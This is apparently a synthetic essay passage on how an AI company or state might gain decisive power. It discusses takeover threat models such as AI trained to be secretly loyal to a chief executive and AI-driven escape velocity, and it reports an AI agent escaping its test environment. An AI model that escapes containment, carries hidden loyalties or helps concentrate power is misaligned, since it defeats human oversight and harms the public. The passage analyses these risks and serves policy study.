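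Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might defeat nuclear deterrence. It could expose submarines by making the oceans "transparent", find every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped any remaining missiles. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact but lets its holder win every other kind of contest, for example with cyberweapons that destroy a country's infrastructure. A rival facing this lesser advantage could still threaten nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but could hardly do so to win a trade dispute or protect a distant ally.

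Disarming a nuclear power completely would be very hard. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If an attack had an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, six would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 0.2 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead, the chance of stopping them all would be about 55 percent.

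The weapons' chances of being disabled might not be independent, because one flaw in the command system could disable many at once. Delaney thinks even superintelligence would struggle to exploit such a flaw, since governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Delaney also expects dozens of warheads to survive an attack by swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers. The other side would also adapt. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia developed new weapons to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

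For a while, a rival could probably keep some ability to retaliate. But the leader would not need to be certain of disarming the rival if it could persuade the rival that resistance was hopeless. The rival would be most dangerous earlier, while it still had a working deterrent but expected to lose it. Ferguson believes China may already be thinking about "getting its retaliation in first". Fear of retaliation would therefore restrain the leader best while its advantage was small, and might give way to war if the advantage grew quickly.

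### Agreed limits

Ferguson concludes that the United States and China should negotiate limits now. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, but he argues that China should want an agreement because it is behind and vulnerable. He proposes that the two countries use their joint lead to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. Limits would then be easier to enforce on everyone else than on the United States and China.

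On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

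The proposal explains why other companies should accept the same limits. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI reports that the pause had "a real competitive cost". A voluntary promise is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, and the proposal's only remedy for that is the hope that everyone will agree.

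On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute was to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

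The Compact goes further than OpenAI's proposal on checking compliance, but it doesn't specify a penalty or who would impose one. The same announcement promises tougher fines under a British cybersecurity law, so the government is willing to specify punishments at home. G20 agreements are not legally binding. Baruch's 1946 plan did include punishments for violators, but that was one reason the Soviet Union rejected it.

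Weak agreements can gain some force later. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, cannot fine a government. But when it puts a country on one of its lists, foreign banks become more cautious about doing business there, and the country's government often changes its laws to get off the list. An AI agreement could gain similar force if the countries that control the supply of advanced chips refused to sell them to violators.

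This would work well against most countries, but the United States controls much of the chip supply and is also the leader that others would most need to restrain. The countries best placed to punish an American violation are the Netherlands (which supplies chip-making machines), Taiwan (finished chips) and South Korea (memory), but all three rely on the United States for their defence.

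## Do the comparisons change if the single actor is a company?

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, but most of the historical comparisons are about states. A company has no territory and cannot tax anyone or raise an army. It is also subject to a government with police, courts and soldiers, whereas no government had authority over the United States in 1945. A company that pulled far ahead would therefore have to deal with its own government before it could dominate other governments.

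### How a government could come to depend on one company

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may come to need it against AI-run fraud, and police against killer drones. For now a government can choose between suppliers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

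Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks there is a good chance this will change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in ability, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. The leading company's AI might become so much better than everything else that only the same AI could defend people against it.

The company might train this AI to be loyal to the chief executive, then sell it to the police and the armed forces. That would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or the company might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

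Cotra suggests two legal requirements. A company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly giving them a different loyalty. An independent body would check both. She also considers keeping several companies level, but a tighter race would leave them less time to make AI safe.

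Compulsory sales could do a lot to keep a lead from growing, but they would also put dangerous models on the market. A strict version of Cotra's rule would have forbidden Anthropic from limiting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. A company could also technically obey the rule by offering its model at a price nobody would pay.

### Escape velocity

An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, treats the problem as a race. A company or government reaches "escape velocity" if it gains self-sustaining power faster than those it threatens can recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. The essay followed a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and two people from Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Dario Amodei, about the idea that a single company might come to dominate.

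The essay's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. All three won quickly at first, but when their expansion slowed, their enemies had time to combine. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side. The essayist therefore thinks one company or country is much less likely to end up dominant if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years than if it happens fast. Early signs of resistance to Anthropic include a price war started by Meta and a coalition of large AI companies in support of open-weight models.

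One reader added a reason to expect companies to grow larger than they used to. Organisations usually become harder to coordinate as they grow, which limits their size. Copies of the same AI could trust and delegate to each other, so a company run by them might not reach that limit.

The examples fit a company badly, because France, Germany and Japan had no government above them. Other states had to form coalitions to stop them, which took years. A company's home government can act alone, using its existing police and courts, so at home the delay comes mostly from failing to see the danger. The essay suggests watching companies' revenue growth for early warning. That would work for a company that sells its best model, but it would miss one that uses its best model only internally.

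### Could a company outgrow the world?

Davidson also applied his model of accelerating growth to a single company, in an appendix to his Forethought essay. The company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It then controls almost all of the world's high-quality mental work. To produce more than half of the world's output, it must also get factories, machines and robots before another company catches up.

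It could not simply buy them. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and even $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on such things, would barely make a difference. The company would have to build equipment that builds more equipment. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubled every month, it would double nine times:

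$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That is more than the rest of the world has, assuming everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2 years and 2 months |
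| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8 years and 8 months |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI reached human level, so he thought the company would probably not succeed. He later decided that human-level AI was the wrong case to consider, because a company with this monopoly would probably have gone through a burst of rapid software progress first, and its AI would be well beyond human level. He now finds a fast enough doubling time more plausible but gives no new figure.

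He expects a company to be better than a country at keeping its technology from spreading, because a company can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But governments would have strong security reasons to step in, and they would have plenty of warning. Even with monthly doubling, the company would own $32 trillion of new factories and robots after five months, all of it on some country's land and far easier to notice than a model in a data centre. Cotra's company seems more dangerous because it gains its power through software.

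### The company that ruled India

The best precedent for a company with the powers of a state is the English East India Company. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with some fortified ports. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, a company force of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, led by Robert Clive, beat an army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a deal with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, with a population of more than 20 million. By the early 1800s the company had about 200,000 soldiers.

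Parliament took nearly a century after the grant of 1765 to bring the company fully under control.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Its trade monopoly, army and government of Bengal |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct political and military policy | Its monopoly and most appointments |
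| 1813 and 1833 | Ended the monopoly, then all the company's trade | Its army and the daily government of India |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | Almost nothing; it dissolved in 1874 |

Parliament first got the opportunity to control the East India Company because the company ran out of money. Its army was expensive, famine had devastated Bengal, and in 1772 it had to ask the government for a loan. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament imposed the first set of controls. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI would probably be very profitable, so its government could not count on a similar opportunity.

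The company could also fight back politically. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 Charles James Fox's government introduced a bill to hand the company's affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would consider anyone who voted for it an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The king then dismissed the government. The law of 1784 was milder, and the company had agreed to it beforehand.

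Even after 1784, ministers struggled to find out what the company was doing, because a letter took about six months to reach India. The 1784 act declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but from 1798 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered huge territories anyway, and London recalled him only in 1805. Officials might be able to reach an AI company's headquarters quickly, but they could be just as badly informed about what its models were doing inside. They would also have much less time to find out than the seven years that passed before Wellesley's recall.

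Despite this, the company never seriously threatened to overpower Britain. Its army was in India, and Britain had leverage over it that the Indian states it conquered lacked. The company relied on the Royal Navy, its directors and officers had homes and families in Britain, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years.

### Cortés and his allies

The Spanish conquerors of the Americas were a much smaller group. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses them to argue that a small force can seize a large region with only a modest advantage. He was thinking mainly of an AI taking over, but also describes the conquests as cases of non-state groups defeating states.

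Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He had no permission for the expedition. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000. In 1520 the inhabitants drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses but returned the next year and captured the city. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized many of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

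Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons can explain all of this. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Spaniards and the Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before.

Critics replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Mexico, and in Peru it had killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his claim to times of chaos, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. The order of events partly supports him, since Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and won important allies before smallpox reached the capital. His claim is less certain for the final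 siege, because the defenders had already been through an epidemic. Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, but he took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them.

The native allies are stronger evidence against the idea that a tiny force won by itself. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army. Most of those who brought down the Aztec empire were its neighbours and subjects, who had their own reasons to hate it. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

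Cortés's reliance on allies weakens the argument that a small advantage beats a large army, but it strengthens the worry that an AI company would not need to fight a government if it could find enough people inside and outside it who wanted the company's help against their rivals. Politicians, generals and investors might each think they were using the company, as the Tlaxcalans probably thought they were using Cortés.

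The Spanish conquests are also poor evidence that a private group can defeat its own government. The Crown soon sent judges and a viceroy to govern Mexico in place of Cortés. In Peru, Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo rebelled in 1544 against royal laws that limited the settlers' power over native people, and his army killed the viceroy. The king then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, who could grant pardons. When the two sides met in 1548, most of Gonzalo's men deserted, and he was executed the next day. Soldiers who could be hanged for treason had good reason to accept a pardon. AI systems loyal to a chief executive might not desert, which is why Cotra wants to regulate how companies train them.

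### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the American government is a recent test of what a state can do to a leading AI company. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

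On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

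Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic without a fair hearing for criticising it in public. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

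On 3 September a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Three weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that AI with too many restrictions might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels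 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The government could hurt Anthropic within hours, but it did not get the two restrictions removed. It also wanted technology from a company it called a threat. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Those alternatives made the threat to drop Anthropic believable, but the Pentagon would not have them in the situation Cotra describes.

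Judge Lin also found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. So a company that sells its AI this way can withhold the next model but not disable the current one. The government's lawyers also feared that Anthropic might secretly shape a model's behaviour before delivering it. Lin saw no evidence that it would, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. But Cotra's double agents are based on the same fear, and it applies to every supplier.

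The dispute also shows a problem with training AI to obey the law rather than the company. The Pentagon asked for every lawful use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic objected that surveillance law predates AI that can assemble a detailed picture of millions of people. An AI that followed only the law would have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Training AI this way protects the public from a company's private aims, but not from a government with new powers that the law doesn't yet limit.

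Ordinary regulation is weaker but more predictable. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models used only internally. Those summaries help the state notice a hidden lead, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €3 billion for a company that takes in €100 billion, and can order a model off the European market. These penalties would not deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy, and a European sales ban would hardly affect a model that an American company never sells.

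### Resistance or takeover?

An AI company today could not resist a determined government for long. It needs electricity, chips and staff, and the police can reach all of them. It would be best protected if the country depended on its services. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the largest AI companies to become political powers that could refuse to serve a whole country, which would be something like a national strike. He notes that this depends on how hard it is for others to catch up.

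One of Cotra's readers thinks a government takeover is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude was a step in that direction. Carvalho also expects AI companies to become part of the security state, and points out that governments took control of factories in major wars, when Ford switched from making cars to making bombers. But courts can block such takeovers. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

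Commentators disagree about whether the government should take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want a few very rich people to own it. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), answers that people make similar demands about every major new technology. Both are partly right. People have called for state control of technologies that turned out to be fairly harmless, but none of those technologies could have given one company the power that Cotra describes.

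If the government took over the company, it would become the single actor, and the comparisons with states would apply again. The takeover would also remove a check, since a company and a government can each refuse the other while they are separate, as Anthropic did. Cotra's reader worries that the president's officials would then decide what values the most advanced AI has. The change might matter less to people abroad. When the Crown replaced the East India Company in 1858, Indians still had no say in who ruled them, and British rule lasted another 89 years.

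A government might take over an AI company gradually. For 74 years after 1784, ministers directed the East India Company's policy while its own employees governed India. An AI company could keep its name and shareholders while officials decided who may use its best model. An outright takeover risks losing the staff. In 1858 the Crown took over the East India Company's European regiments without asking the soldiers, and about 10,000 of them left after protests. Researchers could also quit a nationalised AI company, but the government would keep the model, and the more of the research the model could do, the less the government would need them.
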